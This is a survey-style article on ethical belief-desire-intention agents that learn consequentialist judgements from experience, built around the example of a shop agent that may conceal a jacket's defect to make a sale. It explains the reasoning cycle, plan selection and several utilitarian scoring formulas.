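# Bottom-up consequentialist ethical agents built on the belief-desire-intention architecture

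## What these agents are and where the idea came from

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that decides what to do using explicitly stored beliefs, desires and intentions. Most BDI agents have no ethics, but a small family of designs adds some. These agents judge their own actions by the consequences for other people, and they learn those judgements from experience, whereas in more conventional designs a programmer writes moral rules in advance. The idea belongs to machine ethics, the field that tries to enable computers and robots to make moral decisions. The clearest example comes from two computer scientists in Iran, Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee (2009), whose *Casuist BDI-Agent* extended the BDI architecture with ethical reasoning from past cases.

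In a companion paper, *Using CBR for Eliciting Applied Ethics of a Domain*, Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee (2009) illustrate the problem with a selling agent whose only goal is to increase income. (CBR is case-based reasoning, an AI method that solves a new problem by adapting the stored solution to an old one.) The agent could be a robot in a shop or the software of an online store. A customer asks for an item with properties a, b and c, but the agent has only an item with properties a, b and d. For example, the customer might want a light, blue, waterproof jacket when the shop has only a light, blue, windproof one. The agent can probably improve its chance of a sale by concealing the details, and its goal gives it no reason not to.

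### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

This literature uses "agent" in a minimal sense. For Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee, an agent is a computer system that senses its environment and acts on it autonomously to meet its design objectives. Philosophers often require more. *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field by Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), cites the philosopher Kenneth Himma, who says a moral agent must make free choices, deliberate about what it ought to do, and apply moral rules correctly in standard cases. Himma adds that moral agency requires consciousness, which current systems do not seem to have. The survey uses the term "ethical machine" to avoid this dispute.

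A BDI agent's beliefs are the information it holds about its environment, itself or others. Beliefs may be false. If the supplier mislabelled the jacket as waterproof, the shop agent believes the label and conceals nothing when it repeats the claim. A desire is a state of affairs that the agent would like to bring about, and desires may conflict, as higher income and a contented customer sometimes do. An intention is a desire or plan that the agent has committed itself to. Once the agent has settled on selling the windproof jacket, it pursues that sale until it has a reason to stop, such as the customer leaving. The agent repeatedly senses, updates its beliefs, chooses and acts, in a loop that programmers call the reasoning cycle.

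Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, points out that people attribute beliefs and desires even to ordinary software, for example by saying that a word processor "believes" a word is misspelled and "wants" to correct it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, and it is useful for predicting what a complicated program will do, whatever the program is like inside. In a BDI agent, the words also name actual parts of the program, because the programmer has made beliefs, desires and intentions separate stores of data that the program reads and changes. This does not show that the program believes or wants anything in the way a person does.

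### Judging by consequences

Consequentialism is the family of ethical theories on which an act is right or wrong only because of its outcomes. In the jacket example, suppose that the agent keeps quiet, the customer buys the jacket, and a week later he gets soaked. A consequentialist weighs the shop's profit and the customer's short-lived pleasure against the soaking and the annoyance, and condemns the sale if the harm is greater. A deontologist, who judges acts by rules and duties, condemns the sale because the agent broke a duty not to deceive, and would do so even if it had never rained. A virtue ethicist, who judges acts by the character they show, asks whether an honest shopkeeper would have acted this way. Particularists distrust all such general answers and treat rules only as rules of thumb, because they think that whether a feature matters depends on the rest of the situation. If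 the customer wanted the jacket as a stage costume, for example, its failure to keep out rain may not matter morally at all.

The theories also disagree about how much the agent's state of mind matters. Tolmeijer and colleagues give the case of John, who tries to deceive Sally about the shortest way to work but is misinformed and so tells her the truth. A Kantian will call his action wrong despite its good result, while consequentialists largely disregard what he intended. This makes it slightly odd to pair consequentialism with BDI, since a BDI agent represents its intentions explicitly, and a strict consequentialist has little use for them, though a deontologist would want to inspect them. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee depart from the strict view by including the actor's responsibility and the voluntariness of the act in their list of things to evaluate, along with the amount and duration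 of the pleasure and displeasure it causes. In the shop example, however, they calculate only with pleasure and displeasure.

Consequentialists also disagree about what the principle applies to. Act utilitarians apply the principle of maximising well-being to each act. Suppose the year is dry, the customer wears the jacket happily, and the shop has its profit. Act utilitarians would say that the concealment was right, and that telling the truth would have been wrong if it had prevented the sale, because the shop would have lost its profit and the customer a jacket he enjoyed. Rule utilitarians adopt the moral rules that maximise well-being in the long run and judge acts by those rules. A rule of honest selling presumably produces more well-being than a rule of hiding defects, so they approve of telling the truth even in the dry year.

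Hedonistic act utilitarianism is the most important theory for BDI agents of this kind. It goes back to Jeremy Bentham and judges each act by the total pleasure and displeasure it causes everyone affected. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that nearly all consequentialist systems in machine ethics use act utilitarianism, so they dropped the distinction between acts and rules from their classification. The preference is probably practical, since scoring one sale requires estimating its effects on a few people, whereas scoring a rule requires estimating what would happen if sellers in general followed it. But an agent that learns from the scores of single acts also inherits the weakness of judging act by act, because a customer who never notices that the seller concealed something will report that he is pleased.

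### Writing ethics in or letting the agent learn it

"Consequentialist" describes what makes an act right, and "bottom-up" describes how the agent reaches its verdicts. The term "bottom-up" comes from Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial Morality* (2005), which classified approaches to building ethics into machines as top-down, bottom-up or hybrid. Most later writers have adopted this classification.

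In a top-down approach, designers write ethical principles or rules into the agent before it acts. The shop's programmers might forbid the agent to stay silent about any property that the customer has asked for. This makes the agent's behaviour predictable and lets designers draw on existing moral knowledge, though they risk distorting that knowledge when they translate it into something a machine can process. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) add in *Why Machine Ethics?* that the principles philosophers propose often recommend incompatible actions, or fail to recommend any. They say that an agent that treats ethics as a set of constraints has a "bounded morality", meaning that it behaves inoffensively as long as every situation it meets fits the constraints its designers foresaw.

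In a bottom-up approach, the agent acquires its ethical judgements from cases, labelled data or feedback. The shop agent might conceal the defect, hear from an angry customer, and record the sale as a bad one to avoid next time. Tolmeijer and colleagues class neural networks, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evolutionary computing as bottom-up methods. They say the main danger is that the machine learns the wrong rule or cannot extend the right one to situations missing from its training data. Allen and colleagues note that raising children does not reliably produce moral human beings, and they question how reliable a similar process would be for machines.

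Hybrid approaches write part of the ethics in advance and leave the agent to learn the rest. A programmer could, for example, fix an absolute ban on lying and let the agent find out from feedback how much detail customers want. (Some writers also call a machine hybrid when it combines two ethical theories, say duties with a utilitarian tie-break. That is a separate matter, since designers can write both theories in by hand.)

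Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee argue for learning ethics bottom-up because the applied ethics that philosophers have written is usually too abstract and general to check a machine's conduct against. "Be honest in trade", for example, does not settle what to say about a windproof jacket. Case-based reasoning suits subjects in which the theory is weak or hard to formalise. Its counterpart in moral philosophy is casuistry, an old method that settles a new moral case by comparing it with cases already judged, and the Casuist BDI-agent is named after it. The agent uses a utilitarian measure to evaluate acts, but its reasoning about them is more particularist. Tolmeijer and colleagues think that case-based methods and their relatives come closest to a working version of particularism.

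Agents that are both bottom-up and consequentialist do not fit neatly into the usual categories. In *Computational Machine Ethics*, a more recent survey, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) associate evaluating consequences with top-down decision-making, and datasets or examples with bottom-up decision-making. They add that the labels are partly subjective. The two surveys also disagree about case-based reasoning, which Zhong and colleagues list as bottom-up and Tolmeijer and colleagues mention among the top-down techniques.

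### How much ethics is in the machine

The philosopher James Moor classified machines differently, by the role ethics has in them. He set out this classification in 2006 and restated it a year later with four kinds of agent.

An *ethical-impact agent* is any machine whose actions have good or bad effects, intended or not. Moor's example is the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the need for slave boys to ride in races. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine, for example, is honest in the sense that it pays out the right amount, though it has no representation of honesty. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and use it to determine what to do. A *full ethical agent* can do this too, and also has features that people usually ascribe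 to themselves, such as consciousness, intentionality and free will.

The shop agent with only an income goal is an ethical-impact agent. If the programmers make the online store display every property of every jacket, they have turned it into an implicit ethical agent. An agent that stores the verdict "concealing this was unethical" and consults it before the next sale looks like an explicit one. Moor says that explicit agents act *from* ethics and not merely according to it. He conceded that the distinction between implicit and explicit agents may in some cases be a matter of degree, and Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) later devoted a paper to it, *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee suggest that designers could use the ethical codes their agent has gathered from its cases to construct an implicit ethical agent.

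In 2007, Moor thought an explicit ethical robot was still "futuristic". By 2020, Tolmeijer and colleagues had collected 49 papers describing 48 machines that were explicitly sensitive to ethical variables. That number somewhat overstates the field's progress, because they included any system described in enough detail for someone to build it. Zhong and colleagues still describe explicit agents as the kind researchers mainly want to build. Allen and colleagues see the engineering task as getting artificial agents to act as if they were moral agents, which does not require a view on whether a machine could really be one.

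### From Bratman to the Casuist agent

The BDI strand began in philosophy. Michael Bratman's book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) dealt with intentions directed at the future, such as a plan to travel next week. In his sense, an intention, unlike a desire, lets a person stop considering the options that conflict with it, which saves a good deal of deliberation. That is attractive for a program with limited time to compute, and Bratman helped develop the software architecture that grew out of his theory. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned it into a formal and practical account of software agents, which they summarised in *BDI Agents: From Theory to Practice* (1995).

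Machine ethics developed separately. The journalist Mitchell Waldrop used the name in 1987, the year Bratman's book appeared. Early work includes Peter Danielson's *Artificial Morality* (1992), about virtuous robots for virtual games, and James Gips's 1995 sketch of a utilitarian calculation for robots. The subject became a recognisable field about a decade later. Papers from the machine ethics symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2005) include a project for a utilitarian mobile robot, an implementation of two ethical theories, and a comparison of bottom-up and top-down approaches. Allen and colleagues recall two other projects from that meeting, a neural network for evaluating ethical decisions and a tool for analysing rules through cases. By 2004, other researchers had combined case-based reasoning with BDI agents for purposes unrelated to ethics, such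 as searching the web and guiding tourists.

Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee combined these strands in 2009. They presented the shop agent in San Francisco in October and the Casuist BDI-agent in Shanghai in November. In a third paper that year, *An artificial neural network approach for creating an ethical artificial agent* (Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee, 2009), they developed a neural network, rather than a memory of cases, to determine whether an action is ethically permissible, and made it part of a BDI agent's reasoning.

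Few papers have combined BDI, consequentialism and bottom-up learning, and most of those are proposals. The shop paper is typical. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee call their own system "preliminary and imperfect", and they assume the customer feedback in their example, so it shows how the calculation works but gives no evidence that a selling agent would learn to behave well. There is much more work on ethics in BDI agents generally, and on machine learning in BDI agents without any ethics. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, for example, built a process of ethical judgement into a BDI architecture and applied it to managing financial assets. More than fifteen years after *Casuist BDI-Agent*, *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (2025) still described a unified architecture for ethical theory and learning as "an open challenge".

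## How a BDI agent forms beliefs and desires and acts on them

The world changes while an agent thinks. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, designed a software architecture to deal with this problem. An agent with unlimited computing power could work out at every instant which action has the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A real agent that tried this would often finish after the facts it started from had changed. For example, if the shop agent compared every jacket, price and sales pitch before answering, the customer would leave before it finished.

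Intentions reduce the amount of reasoning an agent has to do. They rule out conflicting options, as Bratman had already argued, and give the agent's reasoning a starting point. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, someone who has planned to attend a meeting at a certain hour only has to work out how to get there, and she can plan the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be there. Her plans are usually partial. She may decide to buy a book without deciding whether to pay with cash or a card. Planning to spend all her cash at lunch would then rule out paying for the book in cash, but she could still buy it with a card.

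### One pass through the cycle

In the shop example, Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee give the seller agent three kinds of information: details of the shop's items, its goal of more income and the basic actions it can take to reach that goal. The human buyer wants the waterproof jacket (properties a, b and c), but the shop has only the windproof one (a, b and d). Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee describe the negotiation only in outline, so the finer details in this run of the cycle are illustrative.

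Designs differ in the order of the steps, but a typical reasoning cycle looks like this:

```
repeat
    percepts   := sense()
    beliefs    := revise(beliefs, percepts)
    desires    := generate_options(beliefs, intentions)
    intentions := filter(beliefs, desires, intentions)
    plan       := select_plan(intentions, beliefs, plan_library)
    execute_next_step(plan)
    intentions := reconsider(intentions, beliefs, desires)
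end repeat
```

The brackets hold what goes into each step, and the word on the left is what comes out.

Sensing turns camera images, speech or typed messages into percepts, pieces of data the program can use. Here the percept is that the customer wants a light, blue, waterproof jacket. Sensing can fail because it rarely covers the whole situation. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) gives the example of an air-traffic system that receives wind readings only from some aircraft and only at some times and places. If the customer needs the jacket for a week in the mountains but doesn't say so, the agent cannot take the mountains into account later in the cycle.

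The belief revision function takes the new percepts and the old beliefs and produces an updated set. In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) say it ensures that new information does not logically contradict what the agent already believes. The function can still accept a false percept or keep an outdated belief, such as that a jacket is in stock when someone bought it an hour ago. In the practical version of the architecture that Rao and Georgeff describe, the agent explicitly stores only simple facts about the present state of the world, with no "or" and no "if". The shop agent can store the fact that the jacket is not waterproof, but it cannot store as one of these facts the belief that the customer will get wet if it rains.

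Next, the agent generates options. This step takes its beliefs and current intentions and returns desires, most of which originate with the designer. The programmer gave the shop agent a desire for income, and when a customer arrives, this becomes a desire to sell him something. Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, built a formal vocabulary for recording which beliefs motivated a desire and which desire an intention fulfils. This helps to trace a desire back to the belief that triggered it, but does not explain why the agent has a desire for income at all. Saadi, Maamri and Sahnoun (2012) add a layer of motives above the desires. Each motive has a priority, an intensity that changes with circumstances, and a list of alternative goals it can produce. But someone still has to supply the motives, and the paper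 does not cover how the goal generator works or how to calculate what each goal is worth. This step typically fails by omission, since the agent will not generate a desire for contented customers unless someone has given it one.

Writers on BDI agents disagree about what a goal is. Saadi and colleagues adopt the view that a goal is a description of an objective, and that desire and intention are two attitudes an agent can have towards it. In their design, an agent intends a goal only while the goal is "active", meaning that the agent is committed to it and working to achieve it. The agent only desires a goal that is waiting for a usable plan, or that a conflicting goal has blocked or interrupted. So the agent desires to sell the jacket while it is busy with someone else, intends to sell it once it starts on the sale, and goes back to desiring it if a more urgent task interrupts. Other writers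 keep the word "goal" for desires that are consistent with each other. Rao and Georgeff distinguish desires from goals partly because desires may be incompatible, although the logic they set out in the same paper requires desires to be consistent. Writers disagree less about intentions, which should be consistent with each other. For example, an agent can desire both to close early and to serve every customer, but it should not intend both.

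The filter determines which desires become intentions. In Bratman and colleagues' account, it first checks each option quickly against the agent's existing plans, and only the options that pass are compared in full. Suppose the shop agent has committed to selling from stock today. Ordering a waterproof jacket from the supplier conflicts with that commitment, so the filter removes the option before the agent compares it with anything. To save time, the check must take much less computation than full deliberation, and such quick checks make mistakes. A "leaky" filter lets through incompatible options, while a "clogged" one blocks compatible ones. In the shop, a clogged filter might remove the supplier option even though the agent could have taken the order and still sold the windproof jacket to somebody else.

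### Choosing a plan

The agent now intends to sell this customer a jacket from stock, and it needs a plan. In most BDI systems, as Agiollo and Omicini note, the agent does not work plans out for itself but takes them from a library written in advance. Anand Rao designed a small programming language for such agents, AgentSpeak, in 1996, and programmers now use it mainly through an interpreter called Jason. A plan for the shop agent might look like this:

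```
+!sell_to(Customer)
    :  wants(Customer, waterproof) & in_stock(Jacket)
       & not waterproof(Jacket)
    <- praise(Jacket);
       offer(Jacket, Customer).
```

The first line is the trigger, where `+!` means that the agent has just acquired a goal, in this case to sell something to a customer. The context condition comes after the colon, and the agent can use the plan only if its beliefs satisfy it. Here the customer must want a waterproof jacket, a jacket must be in stock, and the agent must have no belief that this jacket is waterproof. (In Jason, `not` means that a belief is absent, so a stock list that omits waterproofing has the same effect as one that lists the jacket as not waterproof.) The body comes after the arrow and lists the steps in order. A step can be a basic action, as both are here, or a further goal for which the agent has to find another plan.

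Suppose the programmer has also written an honest plan, with the same trigger and context, which begins by telling the customer that the jacket is not waterproof. Both plans are now applicable, and because their contexts are the same, the agent can't use its beliefs to choose between them. AgentSpeak leaves the choice to a selection function, which the designer can write. By default, Jason takes the applicable plan that comes first in the program, so whether the agent is honest would depend on the order of the two plans.

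A designer can also have the agent score the plans. Saadi and colleagues use a formula from earlier work:

net utility = r × (U + (1 − c)) / 2

U is the value of the goal, c is the cost of carrying out the plan, and r is the probability that the plan achieves the goal, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose 60 per cent of customers who ask for a waterproof jacket would leave if the agent told them the truth, and all would buy if it kept quiet. Then r is 1 for the concealing plan and 0.4 for the honest one. If U is 0.8 and c is 0.2 for both, the concealing plan scores 0.8 and the honest plan 0.32. The cost c does not include the harm to a customer who gets soaked.

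Plan selection fails when no plan applies, because the agent then has an intention it cannot act on. The plan library also limits what the agent can choose. Rao and Georgeff describe OASIS, an air-traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport, in which an aircraft agent could in principle meet its arrival time by flying low at full speed. The designers wrote plans only for the most fuel-efficient trajectories, so the agent never considers the wasteful ones. A programmer could make the shop agent honest in the same way, by leaving the concealing plan out of the library, and its honesty would then be built in by design, like that of Moor's cash machine.

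In this run, the agent selects the concealing plan from its library. It carries out the first step by truthfully praising the jacket's colour and weight. On the next pass it offers the jacket, still without mentioning rain, and the customer buys it. Execution can also fail, for instance if the customer walks out halfway through or the payment does not go through, and the agent finds out only when it senses again. In Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee's example, the seller agent reaches the same outcome more directly. It finds no similar sale in its past experience, so it reasons from its income goal instead.

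### When to think again

The cycle ends with reconsideration, which takes the current intentions, beliefs and desires and returns the intentions that the agent will keep. In Rao and Georgeff's version, the agent drops the desires it has fulfilled and the intentions it has carried out, along with any that have become impossible. It is harder to say when an agent should reconsider a decision that it could still carry out. Classical decision theory would have it choose again whenever the situation changes, but it may then spend so long reconsidering that it hardly acts. If it instead runs to the end like an ordinary computer program, it may finish a plan that no longer makes sense.

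Bratman and colleagues use a "filter override", a list of conditions under which the agent will reconsider a plan even though a new option conflicts with it. If the list is too sensitive, the agent keeps stopping to deliberate and its plans no longer save it any time. If it is not sensitive enough, the agent ignores options it would have preferred had it considered them. The override is also an obvious place for moral considerations. A designer could program the shop agent to reopen the sale whenever a customer mentions a safety reason for wanting a property, but would have to think of that condition beforehand.

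Rao and Georgeff describe the options as commitment strategies. A commitment consists of what the agent undertakes to maintain and the condition under which it gives up. They apply the idea only to intentions, because an agent has no direct control over its beliefs and desires. A blindly committed agent refuses any change in its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitment, so a shop agent of this kind would keep trying to sell the jacket after a colleague had reported it sold. A single-minded agent accepts the new belief and drops the sale. An open-minded agent also lets changes in its desires end a commitment. If, halfway through the sale, the shop's owner gave the agent a desire for contented customers, only an open-minded agent could abandon the sale for that reason.

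Rao and Georgeff think the right strategy depends on the application. In OASIS, the agent that schedules landings is single-minded. Once it has chosen a sequence, it keeps to it until it believes that all the aircraft have landed in that order, or no longer believes that the next aircraft can meet its assigned time. If the wind changes but every aircraft can still arrive on time, the agent keeps the sequence, whereas classical decision theory would require it to recalculate the whole sequence. This seems sensible for landing aircraft but is less attractive in the shop. Suppose the customer mentions, as he is paying, that he is off to the mountains. A single-minded agent will add this to its beliefs but continue with the sale, because the sale is still possible.

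### Beliefs and desires from a decision tree

Decision theorists have asked why an agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions when it could calculate with probabilities and utilities. Rao and Georgeff answered by deriving all three from a decision tree. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff, 2013), first presented in 1991, gives the fullest version of this derivation.

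A decision tree has decision nodes, where the agent chooses; chance nodes, where the outcome is outside the agent's control; and end points, each with a number for its payoff. Rao and Georgeff remove the chance nodes one at a time until none remain. For each possible outcome at a chance node, they make a copy of the tree in which that outcome happens. The resulting trees branch only on the agent's own choices. Each tree represents one way the world might be, which logicians call a possible world, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of the chance outcomes it fixes.

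The probabilities of the worlds become the agent's beliefs, and the payoffs on the paths through each world become its desires. A decision rule, such as maximising expected utility, selects the best path or paths, which become the agent's intentions.

In one example, Phil is an American politician who is certain to keep his seat in the House of Representatives if he stands again. He could instead run for the Senate, and he could first pay for an opinion poll on the switch. The poll may favour the switch or not, and he may win or lose the Senate race, which gives four possible worlds. The two in which the poll favours the switch have a combined probability of 0.42. Winning a Senate seat is worth 300 to him, keeping his House seat 200, and losing the Senate race 100. If p is his chance of winning the Senate seat, running for it is worth 300p + 100(1 − p), which is more than 200 only when p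 is above one half. The poll is therefore useful only if its result could change whether p is above one half. Phil also believes that he could retire, but he does not seriously consider it, so retirement appears in his belief worlds but not in his goal worlds.

The same method works for the jacket. Suppose the sale brings in a profit of 50 and the customers are as before, so that 60 per cent insist on waterproofing and 40 per cent would settle for windproof if they knew. This gives two possible worlds:

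| Possible world | Probability | Profit if the agent tells | Profit if it conceals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer insists on waterproofing | 0.6 | 0 | 50 |
| Customer would settle for windproof | 0.4 | 50 | 50 |
| Expected profit | | 20 | 50 |

The probability column holds the agent's beliefs and the two profit columns hold its desires. If the agent maximises expected profit, its intention worlds contain only the path on which it conceals the defect.

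The agent still needs intentions under this derivation because it cannot redo the calculation at every step. Rao and Georgeff treat intentions as the stored result of the last decision. An agent also does not always have good estimates of probabilities and payoffs. For those cases, they reduce the numbers to yes or no, so that the agent either believes a proposition or does not, and either desires it or does not. Rules of logic then connect the attitudes. Under a rule they call strong realism, for example, an agent can desire to achieve something only if it believes this is an option. The shop agent cannot desire to sell a waterproof jacket today if it believes it has no way of getting one.

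Another requirement they discuss is that an agent need not intend everything it believes will follow from what it intends. A shop agent with beliefs about the future could intend the sale and believe that the customer will get wet as a result, without intending him to get wet. This matches the ordinary meaning of "intend", but a program that judged the sale only by the agent's intentions would not account for the customer getting wet.

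### What the basic model lacks

The basic cycle includes no learning. The agent's beliefs change constantly, but its plans and the payoffs it attaches to outcomes stay as the designer set them. Once the customer has paid, the agent drops its fulfilled desire and keeps no record of how the sale turned out for him. If he returns a week later to complain that the jacket leaked, the agent treats his complaint as a new percept and responds only if someone has written a plan for complaints. Even then, it will use the concealing plan on the next customer who asks for a waterproof jacket, because that plan still has the highest score. Researchers have since extended almost every part of the cycle with learning.

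The model also has no way to compare outcomes morally. An agent that maximises expected payoff already reasons much as a consequentialist does, but Rao and Georgeff take the payoffs as given, and nothing in the architecture determines whose pleasure and displeasure they should include. If the designer subtracted 60 from the payoff of concealment whenever a customer who insisted on waterproofing got a windproof jacket, the expected value of concealment would fall from 50 to 14, and the agent would tell the truth, which is still worth 20. But the designer would have to know that 60 was the right number, and would need another number for every other way a sale can harm someone. The yes-or-no version of the model cannot even represent a soaking as worse than a lost sale. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee's agent gets its number from the customer after the sale, and with the feedback they assume, the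 concealment scores 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

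## Scoring an action by its consequences

The score of 0.04 comes from a short formula that Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee adapted from earlier work on utilitarian machines. Like those before it, it adds up the pleasure and displeasure an act causes, but the formulas differ in what they count for each person.

### Three formulas

Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, a workshop paper that appeared in a book in 1995, gave the most general version:

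score = Σ wᵢ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the pleasure, happiness or well-being of person i in the situation that results from the act, wᵢ is the weight that person gets, and Σ sums over everyone. Much of the moral disagreement is about the weights. Suppose that concealing the jacket's defect, compared with telling the truth, gives the shop 5 more units of pleasure and the customer 8 fewer. The shop counts as the agent's "self".

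| Weighting | Weight of shop | Weight of customer | Score of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Partial to the shop | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Universalist (classic utilitarian) | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Altruist | 0 | 1 | −8 |

The shop agent whose only goal is income is an egoist on the shop's behalf. With these numbers, concealment scores above zero whenever the customer's weight is less than five-eighths of the shop's. Gips mentions that some people would give extra weight to those who are badly off, so that the total isn't maximised at their expense, and that most people care more about those they know.

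Gips also asks who gets a weight at all, and his doubtful cases include whales, robots and people in terminal comas. *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* argues for a continuous scale of moral standing instead of a classification. A whale could then have a weight between zero and a person's in Gips's formula.

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, started with hedonistic act utilitarianism because they thought it was the one theory that clearly tries to make ethics computable. Their formula, which dates from 2005, adds duration and probability:

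total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

Displeasure counts as negative intensity. The agent works out the total for every act open to it, and the act with the highest total is the right one. If two acts tie for first place, they are equally right.

JEREMY, the program they wrote to apply the theory, needs less information. For each person and each act, the user chooses one of five amounts, from very pleasurable (2) to very displeasurable (−2), and one of three likelihoods: very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). The program multiplies the two and adds up the results, leaving out duration. For the jacket, a user might enter that concealment is very likely to be somewhat pleasurable for the shop's owner (1 × 0.8) and somewhat likely to be very displeasurable for the customer (−2 × 0.5). The total is −0.2. If telling the truth scores 0, JEREMY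 recommends telling the truth. But a user who thinks rain is not very likely would enter −2 × 0.2 for the customer, which would raise the total for concealment to 0.4, and JEREMY would recommend concealment instead.

Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee keep duration and leave out probability, presumably because their agent calculates after the sale, when the customer already knows how he feels:

score = Σ (pleasure × duration) − Σ (displeasure × duration)

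Both sums include everyone the act affects. Their version gives pleasure and displeasure separate durations, which fits the jacket example because a customer can enjoy the jacket for a week and then be miserable for an afternoon.

### The shop sale worked out

The customer gives his feedback in words, which the agent turns into numbers: none is 0, very low 0.2, low 0.4, average 0.6, high 0.8 and very high 1. In the feedback that Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee assume, he reports average pleasure for an average time and high displeasure for a short ("low") time. They leave the shop's own pleasure out for simplicity, so the calculation is:

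(0.6 × 0.6) − (0.8 × 0.4) = 0.36 − 0.32 = 0.04

They then divide the range from 0 to 1 into five equal bands, from lowest to highest: "full unethical", "unethical", "so so", "ethical" and "full ethical". A score of 0.04 falls in the lowest band. From this one sale, the agent extracts the rule that it is "full unethical" to conceal information about an item to sell more.

The paper states that the result lies between 0 and 1. The following check is not in the paper. Each of the two products can be anything from 0 to 1, so one person's score can run from −1 to 1. As a result, an act that affects nobody scores 0 and gets the worst label, while an act that does more harm than good gets a negative score and no label. Adding 1 to the score and dividing by 2 would fix this by putting it on a scale from 0 to 1.

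| Effect on the customer | Score | Label | Rescaled score | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pleasure for an average time, no displeasure | 0.36 | Unethical | 0.68 | Ethical |
| The jacket sale | 0.04 | Full unethical | 0.52 | So so |
| No effect | 0 | Full unethical | 0.50 | So so |
| High displeasure for a short time, no pleasure | −0.32 | None | 0.34 | Unethical |

The first row is the hardest to defend under the original bands, because a sale that pleased the customer and did him no harm counts as bad. With the bands corrected, the jacket sale is "so so". The customer got slightly more pleasure than displeasure from it, so a hedonist who considered only him would have to call it marginally good. The agent's rule against concealment therefore depends on where the original bands were placed, and a designer who corrected them would lose the rule.

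The bands also work only for one person. If the shop's pleasure were average and lasted an average time, it would add 0.36 and raise the score for the same concealment to 0.40, or "so so" on the original scale. With ten people, the score could range from −10 to 10. Dividing by the number of people would keep the score in the original range, but it would replace the total with an average, and the two can rank acts differently. An act that gives one person 0.5 has a higher average than an act that gives ten people 0.4 each, though the second produces eight times as much pleasure.

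More fundamentally, the bands rate an act on its own, whereas act utilitarianism compares it with the alternatives. An act that scores 0.04 is right if telling the truth would have scored less, and wrong if telling the truth would have scored more. The customer can't supply the score for telling the truth, because he can only report on the sale that took place.

### Forecasts and feedback

Scoring can enter the reasoning cycle before the agent acts or afterwards. To score acts beforehand, the agent has to forecast, either when it filters its options or when it chooses between plans. It then needs the expected value of each act:

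EV(a) = Σ P(o | a, B) × V(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. P(o | a, B) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does a, given its beliefs B, and V(o) is the value of that outcome. Any of the three formulas can be used to calculate V(o) once the outcome is fixed.

According to Gips, a robot that scores actions by their consequences needs a way to describe the situation, generate possible actions, predict what each would lead to, and evaluate the result. Only the evaluation is specifically ethical, though he thinks prediction is extremely difficult. Prediction requires a causal model, a description of what leads to what, and a practical BDI agent's simple beliefs about the present do not supply one.

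The verdict can depend on where the causal model stops. Suppose the chance of rain is one half, and that a customer who was kept in the dark scores his purchase at 0.04 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry. As before, 40 per cent of customers would buy the jacket even if the agent told them the truth. They would know what to expect, so they score the purchase at 0.36 in any weather. The other 60 per cent would leave. Counting only customers:

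EV(conceal) = 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.20

EV(tell) = 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.144

Concealment scores higher than telling the truth, even though the sum excludes the shop's profit, because in the model nothing happens to a customer who leaves. If he instead buys a waterproof jacket next door, which he would score at 0.64, telling the truth scores 0.528, well above concealment.

Deciding how far such a model must trace an action's effects is an old problem for consequentialists. Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, considers the objection that a machine would have to be virtually omniscient to reach a verdict. He replies that it only has to do as well as a human moral agent, and that it could use human heuristics, such as giving heavy weight to its immediate surroundings and discounting distant effects. This makes the calculation manageable, but it would favour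 a dishonest seller, because the shop gets its money at once while the buyer gets soaked a week later and somewhere else.

Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee's agent scores an action after taking it, which needs no causal model because the outcome has already happened and the agent only has to ask about it. By then, any harm has also happened. An agent that starts without experience has to conceal a defect from at least one customer before it can learn that this is bad. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee propose gathering experience in a simulation of the trade, which could spare real customers, although the buyer in their example is a human being.

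Feedback reflects what an action actually caused, while a forecast estimates what it is likely to cause. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, notes that some consequentialists judge an act by its actual consequences and others by those one could expect, given the probabilities. If the agent honestly sells a good waterproof jacket and the customer turns out to be allergic to the lining, the feedback is terrible, even though the sale was the best choice given what was known. One customer's report is therefore weak evidence about a way of selling. The average over many similar sales is better, because luck tends to cancel out. An agent can combine the two methods by storing its feedback scores and using them as rough forecasts for later sales.

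### A robot that looks ahead

The best-documented machine that forecasts consequences is a small wheeled robot, though it isn't a BDI agent and doesn't learn. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave it a "consequence engine", a simulator that models the robot and its surroundings. The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and influences its choice of action, much as an ethical governor does in some BDI designs.

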